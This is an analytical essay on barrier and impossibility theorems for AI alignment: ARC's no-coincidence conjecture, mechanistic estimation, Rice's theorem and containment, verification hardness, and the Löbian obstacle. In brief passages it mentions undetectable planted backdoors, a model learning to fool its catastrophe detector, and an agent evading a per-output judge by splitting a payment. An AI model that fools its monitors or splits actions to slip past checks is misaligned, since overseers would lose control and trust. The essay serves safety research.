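The conjecture is a weaker form of NP = coNP, the claim that whenever every "yes" answer to a problem has a short checkable proof, so does every "no" answer. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false. If the verifier had to reject every explanation for all circuits without property P, and not just for 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This is because any ordinary circuit D can be converted into a reversible circuit that receives strings x, y and z, leaves all three unchanged if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z otherwise. The reversible circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1, and showing that a circuit never outputs 1 is among the hardest problems in coNP.

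If NP = coNP, every circuit with property P has a short proof that it does, so the conjecture holds as long as at least 99% of random circuits lack the property. Hilton considers this condition very likely, and says that the Center would have to abandon the conjecture without it. Given this condition, refuting the conjecture without unproved assumptions would prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. Anyone attempting this would face relativization and the other barriers to separating those classes. A refutation that assumes some unproved hypothesis from cryptography seems more realistic. The Center suspects that the conjecture is true but impossible to prove from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by sheer luck.

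A refutation would show that every efficient verifier either misses some circuits with the property or accepts explanations for more than 1% of random circuits. Here, that would count as a barrier theorem against explaining rare behaviour with short, checkable strings. It would rule out a large class of methods because the conjecture does not restrict what π contains. For instance, if someone had disguised a simple circuit, π could contain the original and a record of how they disguised it. A refutation would have to show that there are circuits for which even the most helpful string of reasonable length is useless.

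Displaying such a circuit is difficult, because anyone who proves that it has property P has probably also produced an explanation. Eric Neyman, who works at the Center, has noted that a refutation could avoid this difficulty by showing that every verifier misses some circuit, without identifying which one. He also reports that small reversible circuits in the Center's experiments had very obvious structure that gave them the property. This is weak evidence for the conjecture, since a small circuit is unlikely to have the property for an obscure reason anyway. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself.

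Aaronson doubts the conjecture but agrees with the Center that the property is too rare to be luck. They disagree about whether its cause must be expressible in a short string that an efficient algorithm can check. The Center says a refutation of the conjecture might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable and turn to other research.

### From circuits to neural networks

A conjecture about reversible circuits would be more useful if it also applied to neural networks. For this reason, *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) establishes the condition mentioned earlier, that a nonlinear activation function must average zero over normally distributed inputs.

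Their proof follows the correlation between two inputs from layer to layer. If the inputs are uncorrelated, one layer gives them a correlation equal to the square of the activation function's average, divided by the average of its square. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and its square has an average of 1/2. Uncorrelated inputs therefore have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer. Further layers push the correlation towards 1, until the network treats almost all inputs alike.

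Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU makes the average zero and reverses the trend. For two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives these values:

| Activation function | At the start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| ReLU minus 1/√(2π) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

(Aaronson's talk gives the constant as 1/√π, which seems to be a mistake, since subtracting it would leave an average of about −0.17.) Tanh is symmetrical around zero, so it needs no correction.

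These results rely on an approximation that ignores some effects of finite width. The remaining dependence between outputs is only inversely proportional to the network's width, so making it exponentially small may take an exponentially wide network. Mathematicians have already proved exponentially small dependence for random reversible circuits of polynomial size. Dunbar and Aaronson still prefer networks because networks are closer to the systems people want to understand.

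They also state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks, with "no input makes all the outputs negative" as the rare property, and say that they are agnostic about whether it is true. As printed, this version seems to need a correction. Its networks have n input bits and n outputs, so the expected number of inputs that make all the outputs negative is 2ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 1. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have the property by chance. The conjecture requires an explanation for every network with the property, but allows explanations for only 1% of random networks. The version in Aaronson's talk has 2n input bits, which raises the expected number to 2ⁿ and makes the property rare, as intended.

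### The matching sampling principle

The no-coincidence conjecture is about whether explanations exist, but an explanation that nobody can find or use would not make an AI system safer. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduced a goal closer to practice, the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate how often a model behaves badly is to run it on random inputs and count the bad outputs. The Center conjectures that an algorithm can do at least as well by analyzing the model's structure.

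Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions are met, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and detecting it by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew this structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about a million runs each, and multiply the results.

According to the principle, every network architecture has an estimator that receives the network's parameters θ, an explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ, and a tolerance ε. The estimator must take no more time, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs, and its expected squared error must be no larger than that of sampling 1/ε² inputs. For example, ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 samples. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer to a single question, the estimator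 must be accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a word the Center has not formally defined. Roughly, it means that the estimator may not assume that inputs it has not tried behave like those it has. Suppose a network with 20 input bits outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tested, and the explanation so far suggests an average output of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until it received an explanation of why the other inputs should give 1 as well. Whether an algorithm counts as mechanistic therefore depends on what it infers from the data, and not just on which data it uses. Without a formal definition, nobody can prove that all mechanistic estimators fail at some task, so the principle cannot yet be the subject of a barrier theorem. It is more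 relevant than the no-coincidence conjecture, but it lacks an exactly defined class of techniques.

Researchers can still prove positive results, because they only need to exhibit an algorithm that everyone accepts as mechanistic. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer. The algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it. It tracks the activations' averages, their correlations and, for greater accuracy, higher-order statistics.

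For random networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that the basic algorithm matches sampling as the width n grows. When the permitted error is small enough, an improved version is faster than sampling by a factor of n. In tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best algorithms beat sampling across amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. One algorithm estimated probabilities near two in a million with a relative error below 30%, using about as much compute as 5,695 samples. That many samples would usually have contained no such event. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on other random problems, such as estimating what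 share of assignments satisfy a random logical formula.

All these theorems concern random objects, but the models that matter are trained. Wu and colleagues therefore restate the principle for trained models, conjecturing that a mechanistic procedure can match any estimation procedure if it also receives the training trajectory, or whatever other process selected the parameters. If they are right, one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the two programs' strategies, without having them play.

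Access to training matters because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant behaviour in a model that no efficient inspection of the finished weights will reveal. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) therefore describes a plan to watch training and record new structure as it forms. The Center hopes that finding an explanation this way will take about as much computation as training the model. Barrier theorems that cover only the inspection of finished models would not apply to this method. But the Center has no non-trivial example of such structure that it fully understands, and it regards continued failure to find one as a serious warning.

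An estimator also needs a quantity to estimate. In the Center's simplest plan, a detector built from existing AI systems labels each output as catastrophic or not, and developers train the new model to minimize the estimated probability of catastrophe. A model that is smarter than the detector might learn to fool it. The full plan requires a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world, and the Center says in its overview that it has spent very little time on this part recently. Debate can leave human judgement as an oracle because a person answers the last question. Mechanistic estimation requires analyzing the inside of whatever does the scoring, so it cannot treat human judgement as a black box. Aaronson's objection therefore applies more strongly to mechanistic estimation than to debate.

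## Impossibility theorems that cover every AI system

The theorems about debate and model inspection each concern one kind of method. Other researchers have tried to prove results about every program or every neural network, and some conclude that nobody can ever verify that an advanced AI system is safe. Most of this work applies well-known and correct theorems from the theory of computation. The doubtful step is usually the inference that, because no single method works for every system, no method works for the system being built.

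### Rice's theorem and the containment argument

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property of programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how the code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For example, "never prints the word 'fire'" is a semantic property, while "has fewer than 100 lines" is a property of the code that anyone can check by counting.

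The proof relies on the halting problem, which no program can solve. Suppose an algorithm could recognize every program that never prints "fire". To find out whether a program T halts on an input I, one could write a new program that runs T on I, suppressing any output, and then prints "fire". The new program prints "fire" exactly when T halts on I, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem. Therefore no such algorithm exists.

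*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2021) uses the same construction with harm in place of printing. It assumes that an AI system's programming language includes an operation that harms humans and takes a finite time. A program that runs a Turing machine T on input I and then performs this operation is harmful exactly when T halts on I. An algorithm that could decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm anyone would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. The paper defines a containment strategy as one that blocks a system when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. Doing this for every program would require the same impossible algorithm, so no algorithm can contain every program.

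The definition requires a controller that never releases a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one. A more cautious controller could simulate each program in isolation for a million steps and release it only if it finished in that time without doing harm. If this controller can recognize harm when it occurs, it never releases a harmful program, though it also blocks harmless programs that take longer. Alfonseca and colleagues say that the best anyone can hope for is a small but positive error rate, but they do not mention that all the errors could be harmless programs being blocked.

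The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge answered the paper within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers work on particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that just prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict.

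### Systems designed to halt

A small program shows how much the class of programs matters. It takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Nobody has proved that it halts for every starting number. If the programmer adds a limit of 100 repetitions, the program obviously always halts, but it sometimes stops before reaching 1. Starting from 27, for example, it would need 111 repetitions.

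In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues recommend accepting such limits. They agree that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, but stress that this result is about arbitrary systems. Designers could start from a few components with a proven safety property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which would yield infinitely many systems whose safety is known from their construction.

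Ordinary feed-forward networks always halt, because they perform a fixed number of additions, multiplications and activation steps. If the input has L bits, a verifier can check all 2ᴸ inputs. The question is therefore decidable, but checking every input is impractical, since even a 1,000-bit input has about 10³⁰¹ possible values.

Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. A judge function examines each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a fixed output that the judge accepts. Any halting network with this filter meets the judge's standard, so nobody has to verify the network. The filter uses extra computing time and makes some answers less useful. Writing the judge function is again the problem of value specification, and Melo and colleagues recognize it as the main practical difficulty.

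Loops can undo the guarantee, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, a preprint of the same paper. A language model writes until it produces an end-of-text marker, which might never happen, so developers limit the length of its output. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs another limit. The judge also checks only one output at a time, so if it approves any payment below £1,000, an agent can send £1 million in small payments.

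The title of the 2025 paper claims too much, because halting alone does not make safety decidable. For any program T that needs no input, we can write a second program that receives a number n, runs T for n steps, and prints "bad" if T has halted by then and "good" if it has not. The second program halts for every n, but it prints "good" for every n exactly when T never halts. No algorithm can decide whether such programs are safe for every n, because it would also decide whether T halts. Exhaustive checking also needs a limit on the inputs, as in the network example.

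| Programs | Do they halt? | Are all outputs acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary programs | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Programs with a step limit that grows with the input, for inputs of any size | Always | Undecidable |
| Programs with a fixed step limit and inputs of L bits | Always | Decidable by checking 2ᴸ inputs |
| Halting programs with a filter | Always, if the judge function halts | Always, by the judge's standard |

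### The Alignment Trap

Three recent preprints make broader claims, and none lists a peer-reviewed publication. Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025) has two rather different versions of one argument. The first presents four results: verifying safety is coNP-complete, safe policies are scarce, no alignment technique works universally, and the set of safe policies has measure zero. It explicitly makes no claim of philosophical impossibility. The revision has five "pillars of impossibility" and opens with the much stronger claim that alignment through machine learning rests on a logical contradiction.

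The supposed contradiction is that developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for good behaviour, but a model can learn those rules only from examples that cover them completely, and choosing such examples would require the list. The same argument would apply to recognizing cats, since nobody can list the rules for that either. Yet networks learn to recognize cats by generalizing from incomplete examples. They make some mistakes, so the argument may show that perfection is out of reach, but it is not specific to safety.

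The coNP-completeness result is more solid. One harmful input is a short proof that a system is unsafe, but there is no known general way to give a short proof that none exists.

The scarcity of safe behavior among all possible behaviors is much less informative. If a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and each has one safe answer, only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers is safe. The correct set of answers to 100 yes-or-no arithmetic questions is just as rare, yet a calculator can produce it.

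The measure-zero claim has a similar weakness. A set has measure zero if it takes up no volume in the space around it, like a point on a line. Suppose a system multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 10, and only multiplying by exactly 2 is safe. The safe systems have measure zero, but a programmer can still write "2". If any number within 0.01 of 2 is safe enough, the safe systems make up 0.2% of the range. Yao argues that under general conditions the impossibility results still hold when small errors are allowed, but those conditions must exclude simple cases like this one.

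The formal definitions also permit an easy solution. Yao assigns a harm score to each output and calls a policy perfectly safe if all its outputs score zero. The filter that Melo and colleagues describe would make any halting system perfectly safe, as long as a program can compute the score and at least one output is harmless. A system that always gave that harmless output would also be perfectly safe, so the definition captures little of what people want from an AI system.

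Yao's theorem is that the permitted error must approach zero as capability grows. The theorem's stated assumption, that society's tolerance for catastrophe always decreases with capability, is not enough to prove this, because a decreasing quantity can level off above zero. The proof sketch adds the missing assumption that the potential damage grows without limit.

### No Certificate for Alignment

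Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can be sound, complete, and tractable at once. A sound verifier never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one certifies every aligned system, and a tractable one runs in polynomial time. Any two of these properties are possible together. For example, a verifier that certifies everything is complete and tractable.

Agarwal's Theorem 1 rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and tractable. For ReLU networks, the proof assumes P ≠ NP and uses a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple linear conditions is NP-complete. For systems that can carry out any computation, the theorem follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not strictly in this second group, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. For them, the obstacle is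 the amount of computation that verification requires, not undecidability.

By Theorem 2, a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. The argument is that such a verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and two systems can agree on all of those inputs yet differ in how well aligned they are. But Agarwal's verifier receives the whole system, so it can also examine the system's parameters.

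In Agarwal's example, a classifier receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier that reads θ can immediately tell whether the classifier is aligned. A verifier that can only test inputs needs just one test, because an output of 1 for the input 0.05 means that θ is below 0.05. The only aligned classifier this test fails to certify is the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal proves a larger gap between the two verifiers by choosing the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the verifier has chosen its tests, whereas real developers would know their standard in advance.

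Agarwal also trained a network with 32 hidden units to give an output of at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. A fast method called interval bound propagation, which computes guaranteed but often loose limits on the output, could certify at most 49% of this region. This result mainly reflects the looseness of the method, although Agarwal takes it as confirmation of the theorem. Thirty-two ReLU units divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, and the output is linear on each, so a computer can find the exact minimum almost at once. The condition may also fail in parts of the region, since the network reached only 95% accuracy in training.

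### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and self-modification

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that undecidability still arises even though real computers are finite. The argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, and first-order logic is a standard language for describing such structures. Trakhtenbrot's theorem states that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure.

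The proof turns each program into a sentence that describes a finished run, with the program's state and memory at every step. Some finite structure satisfies the sentence exactly when the program halts. The sentence's negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when the program never halts, and no algorithm can list all the programs that never halt.

In a direct reply to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita agrees that an exhaustive search can settle whether a system is safe on one fixed finite machine, but argues that a self-modifying system needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might reach. However, developers who limit a system to hardware below a certain size have only finitely many configurations to consider. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also concerns arbitrary sentences, and some particular sentences are easy to prove. For instance, every queue with finitely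 many people in it has a last person.

The preprint's main new theorem is about rules that rewrite a program into a successor. For any such rule that meets three conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the successor has the same safety status as the original. The conditions are that a successor's behaviour depends only on the original's behaviour, that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor, and that a program which never answers is unsafe and has an unsafe successor. Gumbau Mezquita proves the theorem by applying Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

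The preprint's more worrying corollary does not follow. According to it, no algorithm can tell whether a program's successor will be safe, even if the current program is known to be safe. The preprint's own example contradicts this. There, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rewriting rule removes its answers to every input except 0. No successor is ever safe, so an algorithm can answer "unsafe" every time and be right. The theorem holds in this case only because no algorithm can always tell whether the current program is safe.

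Other rewriting rules do make the prediction impossible, for example if the successor relies on parts of the current program that its safety certificate does not cover. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that designers can avoid the theorem by restricting which changes a system may make to itself, though this somewhat limits its ability to improve.

The preprint also argues that supervision by other AI systems, including debate, cannot help, because an adequate supervisor would have to be as general as the system it supervises and therefore just as hard to verify. But checking a proof takes much less ability than finding one. Gumbau Mezquita's own list of containment strategies includes requiring a system to attach to each action a proof of safety that a simple program can check.

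### What survives

The hardness results hold despite these objections. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can verify even simple conditions for every ReLU network, and current exact methods can take exponential time. Like Nayebi's communication bound, this limits efficiency but does not make the goal unreachable. Agarwal reports that exact tools are practical for moderately sized components, such as embedded controllers. The statistical argument also holds for verifiers that can only test a system from outside, if two systems can give the same results on every test when only one is acceptable.

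Even the hardness results concern the worst networks in a class, and designers can choose networks that are easier to verify. If none of the weights in Agarwal's small network were negative, raising an input could never lower the output, so the lowest output in the region would occur where both inputs are 0.5. One calculation would then verify the condition, however many units the network had, but the restriction would leave the network unable to represent many useful functions.

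The theorems do not show that safe systems cannot exist. If safe systems have measure zero, they are rare under a chosen measure, but developers do not pick systems at random. Undecidability means that no single procedure gives the right verdict on every program, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe.

### Why these theorems are easy to state

None of the undecidability proofs needs a definition of harm. Alfonseca and colleagues' argument would work just as well for the property of printing an even number. This generality is an advantage because a theorem can apply to a definition of safety that nobody has written down. Rice's theorem covers every non-trivial semantic property, so it covers the right definition of safety if that definition is such a property.

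The formal goal is a single procedure that judges every program correctly, whereas developers want to build one useful system and have good reason to trust it. Substituting the formal goal for the developers' goal makes a theorem easy to obtain, but it leaves out the choices developers can make.

*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), a short account of ongoing work in the proceedings of an AI ethics conference, gives two more examples. One is that a simplified version of the problem of checking one's own interpretation of a text is NP-complete. In this version, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and the task is to find a combination that satisfies a set of constraints. With 20 terms, there are only about a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly. The simplification also removes most of what makes a word like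 "harm" hard to interpret.

Young's other result treats harm as a random quantity and states that no specification can contain all the information about it. But if harm were a coin toss and the specification recorded the result, the specification would contain all the information. Young excludes such cases by assuming that harm is external to the specification, so the result depends mostly on that assumption. Exact theorems about "harm" or "alignment" are therefore weak evidence that anyone has captured the problem these words refer to.

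### Whether general systems can stay inside a decidable class

The best defence of the undecidability results is that very general systems may be unable to avoid undecidable questions. Alfonseca and colleagues say that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. They consider machines that run programs in unrestricted languages and take the state of the world as input. People would want these machines to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and Alfonseca and colleagues argue that such problems rule out the restrictions verification needs. The journal article *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) similarly argues from the work of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably.

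This defence partly answers CSER's distinction between arbitrary and particular programs. A Python interpreter is one particular program, but its input can be any Python program, so no algorithm can decide for every input whether the interpreter will halt. An AI agent that writes and runs its own code is in a similar position.

CSER replies that designers could build even a very capable system so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but chooses which ones for reasons that others can often understand.

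Even a system that runs arbitrary programs can have provable limits. If an interpreter has no way to delete files, no program running inside it can delete one. Similarly, a time limit ensures that every program stops. Young proposes similar limits in hardware, such as a maximum speed or force for a robot. Such limits work less well against harm through words, because a system that can give useful advice can usually also give harmful advice.

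Developers could go further and let a system run only code that comes with a checkable proof of safety. The system would then reject some safe code because nobody had found a proof, and it might lose to a less restricted competitor. The important question for this defence is how much ability the system would lose. The undecidability theorems don't determine this, because they show only that the system would reject some safe programs, not whether anyone needs them.

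## What earlier barrier theorems did for research

A barrier theorem can save effort if researchers who learn of it stop trying the methods it rules out. Complexity theory offers fifty years of evidence on whether this happens. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized reasoners and decision-makers, has a shorter record, beginning in 2013.

### Relativization and the discovery of arithmetization

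By participants' own accounts, many researchers spent much of the period between the 1975 theorem and about 1990 looking for more oracles. The history is often told instead as a search for arguments that do not relativize, begun because the theorem showed that the old methods could not settle P versus NP, and successful around 1990 with arithmetization. *Relativization*, a 1992 retrospective by Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues, describes a field that routinely constructed pairs of contradictory oracles, one making a statement true and the other making it false, to show that an open problem was out of reach. In 1984 John Hopcroft observed that nobody had yet solved a problem with such a pair, and that people generally took this to mean the solutions were "beyond the current state of mathematics".

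In 1986 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle under which some coNP problems have no interactive proofs, and they wrongly conjectured that the same was true without the oracle. Babai, in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990), calls the effect of such results an "emotional barrier". The oracle also ruled out proofs with several provers, and Babai says it took courage even to look for one for a problem as hard as the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries that nobody knows how to compute quickly. On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan emailed a few friends that he had found one. By 11 December Carsten Lund, Fortnow and Howard Karloff had turned his method into a proof with one prover, and on 26 December Adi Shamir announced that IP = PSPACE.

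Nisan's approach owed more to program testing than to a search for non-relativizing arguments. Babai and an IEEE Computer Society note on the resulting paper both mention this origin. Richard Lipton had found a way to correct a program that computes permanents accurately for most matrices but not all. To find the permanent of a matrix A, one picks a random matrix B, runs the program on A + B, A + 2B and so on, but not on A itself, and calculates the permanent of A from the results. For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), so that its permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, and B has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The permanent of A + xB is then x² + 7x + 10. The program gives 18, 28 and 40 for x = 1, 2 and 3. Three values determine a quadratic, so its value at x = 0 must be 3 × 18 − 3 × 28 + 40 = 10.

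The Fortnow-Sipser oracle became useful after Nisan proved his result. The result was false relative to the oracle, so his proof had to contain something that did not relativize. The oracle was also the main reason to doubt that one prover could be enough, and Babai says this encouraged people to try the new method on the one-prover case, where they succeeded within two weeks.

Fortnow's *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994) gives other examples of oracles usefully influencing research. Richard Beigel, Nick Reingold and Daniel Spielman concentrated on one question about PP, the class of problems that a randomized machine answers correctly more than half the time, by however small a margin. They did so partly because nobody had found an oracle against the answer they wanted, and they proved that answer. Shafi Goldwasser and Sipser tried to construct an oracle under which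 more rounds of interaction always help a verifier that keeps its coin flips secret. Their failure led them to prove that secrecy gives the verifier no extra power.

Perhaps the largest effect of the 1975 theorem was indirect. It led people towards circuits, though partly because they wanted to construct more oracles. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Sipser found that they could answer oracle questions about the polynomial hierarchy by proving limits on circuits with few layers. According to Hartmanis and colleagues, a subfield of circuit complexity grew out of this work. Razborov and Rudich later classified many of the subfield's proofs as natural.

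### How exact the technique class had to be

Throughout this period it remained uncertain which techniques relativized. In 1977 Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant proved that machines limited to a given amount of memory can solve more problems than machines limited to the same number of steps. Their proof uses essentially simulation and diagonalization, yet Hartmanis and colleagues constructed an oracle under which the two kinds of machine are equally powerful. Standard techniques had therefore produced a result that does not relativize within two years of the barrier theorem. Fortnow attributes most early examples of this kind to oracle models that give some machines inadequate access to the oracle.

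Lipton (2009), in *I Hate Oracle Results*, complained that he knew of no exact test for whether a proof relativizes. Readers pointed him to the axioms that Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani had written in the early 1990s, and he replied that he had not known of them. If a leading complexity theorist could work for years without the exact definition, the barrier must have influenced research mainly through an informal sense of what relativizes. An alignment barrier might likewise be useful before anyone has exactly defined its technique class.

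Fortnow (2009), in *Oracle Results are Good For You*, answered Lipton with the open question of whether P = NP implies P = PSPACE. A problem in PSPACE can be written as a game with polynomially many turns, and P = NP lets one remove the last turn and then each earlier one. But if each removal squares the running time, ten removals turn n steps into n¹⁰²⁴. Ker-I Ko constructed an oracle under which P = NP but P differs from PSPACE, so no refinement of this argument can work if it relativizes. Fortnow added that researchers had only twice proved a theorem when they already knew of an oracle against it, both times in work related to interactive proofs.

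### Williams's theorem and the later barriers

Arithmetization did not spread as far as people had hoped. Fortnow noted in 1994 that it had not yet helped to prove anything outside interactive proofs, and in 2008 algebrization explained part of the reason. Algebrization also gave researchers a convenient way to derive further barriers from communication complexity, which measures how many bits two people must exchange to answer a question when each holds half of the input. Many complexity classes have a counterpart in communication complexity, and if one class's counterpart does not lie inside another's, arithmetization alone cannot prove that the first class lies inside the second. *On the Power of Statistical Zero Knowledge* (2016) derives one barrier this way.

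The best-known result since then is Ryan Williams's proof in 2010 that NEXP does not lie inside ACC⁰. A problem is in ACC⁰ if circuits with a constant number of layers and polynomially many gates can solve it, where the gates are AND, OR, NOT and gates that test whether the number of 1s they receive is divisible by some fixed number. Williams describes his strategy as designing faster algorithms for these circuits and then deriving a lower bound from them. In outline, it works like this:

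1. Suppose every problem in NEXP had small ACC⁰ circuits. The exponentially long solutions to these problems would then have short descriptions, namely small circuits that output any requested bit.
2. A nondeterministic machine could guess such a circuit and check it with Williams's algorithm, which finds out whether any input makes an ACC⁰ circuit output 1 faster than by trying every input.
3. The machine would then solve some problems in less time than they require, according to a theorem that Stephen Cook had proved by diagonalization. The supposition is therefore false.

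In *State of circuit lower bounds now slightly less humiliating*, Aaronson judged that Williams's proof that NEXP is not contained in ACC⁰ overcomes the relativization and algebrization barriers. His reason was that the containment holds relative to some oracles. He was less sure about the natural proofs barrier, which applies only if ACC⁰ circuits can compute pseudorandom functions, and nobody had a good candidate for such a function. If the barrier does apply to ACC⁰, Williams's proof gets around it.

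It is hard to say how much the barriers contributed to Williams's theorem. He took them seriously, and in a column on lower bounds he explains that the usual tools are too abstract to distinguish P from NP (Williams, 2017). But the theorem came from work on algorithms, and a proof can get around a barrier even if nobody designed it to do so.

Other researchers do use the barriers as a checklist. *The Pattern Basis Approach to Circuit Complexity* (2016) proposes a new route to lower bounds and discusses all three barriers. It argues that such a proof would probably not relativize, but offers only a guess that algebrization is no problem either. Geometric complexity theory, a programme started by Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni, translates P versus NP and related questions into algebraic geometry and the mathematics of symmetry. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson called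 it the only approach that even tries to deal with an obstacle he considers bigger than the three formal barriers.

A sceptic can fairly point out that P versus NP is still open. Williams's theorem is a long way from separating P from NP, because NEXP is enormous and ACC⁰ circuits are weak. Progress since then has been slow. *Progress on the Frontier* (2018) describes how Cody Murray and Williams replaced NEXP with the much smaller class NQP. A NEXP machine might take 2 to the power n² steps, while an NQP machine might take 2 to the power (log n)². For n = 1,024, the first is more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps and the second is 2¹⁰⁰.

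The barriers may also have discouraged work that would have succeeded. We know about the case of interactive proofs only because Nisan ignored the discouragement, while people who gave up on other problems left little trace. Fortnow and Sipser's oracle correctly showed that no relativizing argument could give every coNP problem an interactive proof. The mistake, which the 1975 theorem did not cause, was to treat this as evidence that no such proofs existed. *Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious* (2005) argues that researchers can learn about a hard problem from oracles and still attempt it. It constructs an oracle under which every problem in PP has circuits of linear size, although N. V. Vinodchandran had already proved that this is false without the oracle.

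### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied how an AI system could build a more capable successor and be sure it would keep the same goals. Researchers say an agent "tiles" if its important properties persist through a chain of successors.

The difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. These systems can express statements about their own proofs. Martin Löb proved that whenever such a system proves "if B is provable, then B is true" for some sentence B, it also proves B. For example, a system that proved "if '1 = 2' is provable, then 1 = 2" would also prove that 1 = 2. A consistent system therefore cannot prove even this one instance of the claim that whatever it proves is true.

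The technique class consists of agents that act only when they have a proof, in a fixed formal system T, that the action is safe. Building a successor counts as an action. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that such an agent trusts its successors if it can prove that whatever they conclude from the shared axioms will be true. The obstacle then arises as follows:

1. An agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but is better at finding proofs. It needs a proof in T that everything the successor does will be safe.
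2. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because a better reasoner will find actions and proofs that the first agent has not thought of. All it knows is the rule: if the successor takes action b, then T proves that b is safe.
3. To conclude that b really is safe, the agent needs T to prove "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". It needs this for every action b that the successor might consider.
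4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a given b only if T also proves that b is safe. The agent could therefore have its general guarantee only if T declared every one of these actions safe, including the dangerous ones, and then T's proofs would be worthless.

One way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same kind of axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can start a line of a hundred successors, but each has a weaker system than its parent, and the last cannot approve a successor in this way.

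A more promising way around the obstacle is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, although he did not prove that such agents tile. An agent that accepts 99.9% confidence in its successor's conclusions does not need T to prove that T is reliable, but it does need sensible probabilities for mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory does not provide these, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start.

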